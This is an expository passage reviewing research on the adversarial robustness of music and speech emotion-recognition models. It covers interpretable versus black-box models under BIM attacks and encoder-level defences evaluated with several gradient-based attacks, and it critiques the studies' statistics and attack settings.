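In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested whether a model that bases its predictions on understandable properties is harder to fool. They used music rather than speech, training models on 360 film soundtrack excerpts to predict eight ratings, including sadness, tenderness and tension. The ratings are continuous, so an attack cannot flip a label.

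The interpretable model first estimates seven musical properties, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then computes the emotion ratings as weighted sums of these. Hoedt and colleagues compared it with two black-box models. Here "black-box" means that a model's reasoning is hard to inspect, not that the attacker has limited access to it. One of the black-box models has the same seven-value layer but was not trained to make the values match the musical properties. Hoedt and colleagues also trained a robust version of each black-box model on BIM examples.

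| Model | Correlation with the true ratings, no attack | Mean error, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Black-box with seven-value layer | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Interpretable | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Black-box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Seven-value layer, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Under BIM, the errors of the two black-box models grew most. The interpretable model's errors grew much less, about as much as those of the adversarially trained models, although it had never trained on attacked music. Hoedt and colleagues found its advantage over both black-box models statistically significant. However, the sample of 360 in their significance test appears to count the same 36 excerpts once for each of ten training runs, which would overstate the certainty.

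The interpretable model may have been more robust because of its extra training data rather than its interpretability. It trained on ratings of the seven properties for 5,000 music clips as well as the soundtracks, while the black-box models had only the soundtracks.

BIM was also the only attack tested, and its step size of 0.002 was twice its budget of 0.001. After each step, clipping would have put any value with a nonzero gradient at one of its two limits, so the attack couldn't make finer adjustments. Hoedt and colleagues chose these settings by a search on validation data, but smaller steps or an attack that doesn't use gradients might give a different result.

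### Defending pretrained models

Newer work on speech emotion uses larger models and more varied defences. Huang and colleagues mention a transformer whose units communicate in brief pulses, and a combination of adversarial training with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. In the most thorough published test, from October 2026, Mousavi and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on every model, including two adapted to the defence.

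One defence protects a pretrained encoder before anyone knows what task it will be used for. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the encoder's internal representations, with extra weight on the layers that change most. The encoder then learns to reduce these changes while keeping its representations of clean speech close to the originals. In a second stage, developers train a linear emotion classifier on clean clips and widen the distance between the clips and its decision boundaries.

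The table shows accuracy on four emotions from IEMOCAP with wav2vec 2.0 Large.

| Defence | No attack | Under all four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| Stabilising the last layer only | 64.8% | 9.8% |
| Stabilising all layers | 65.2% | 26.5% |
| Stabilising all layers and widening the margin | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| Stabilising all layers, then adversarial training of the classifier | 62.1% | 31.8% |
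| Adversarial training of the whole model for emotion | 62.6% | 38.7% |

This is the best evidence so far that resistance to one attack can carry over to others. The encoder's training used no emotion labels and no attack aimed at them, yet it raised accuracy under label-changing attacks from almost zero to over a quarter. Adding the wider margin left HuBERT with 32.7% accuracy and WavLM with 34.0%. But the attacks still fooled the defended wav2vec 2.0 on about 54% of the clips it originally classified correctly, compared with 38% under full adversarial training.

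Measured accuracy also depended on which attack was used for testing. The defended wav2vec 2.0 scored 34.7% under AutoPGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack), 32.1% under the adaptive attack aimed at the boundary, and 45.8% under an attack designed to be hard to hear. The combined result was 29.6%, so testing with AutoPGD alone would have overstated the model's accuracy by about 5 points. When Mousavi and colleagues used the same encoder to identify speakers, AutoPGD lowered accuracy more than the adaptive attack did, so neither is always the better test.

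More steps and starting points didn't lower accuracy further, so the attacks probably didn't stop too early. But all four attacks rely on gradients, and some of the remaining accuracy may come from gradients that mislead the attacker. A label-only attack at the same signal-to-noise ratio, and perturbations transferred from an undefended encoder, would show whether it does.
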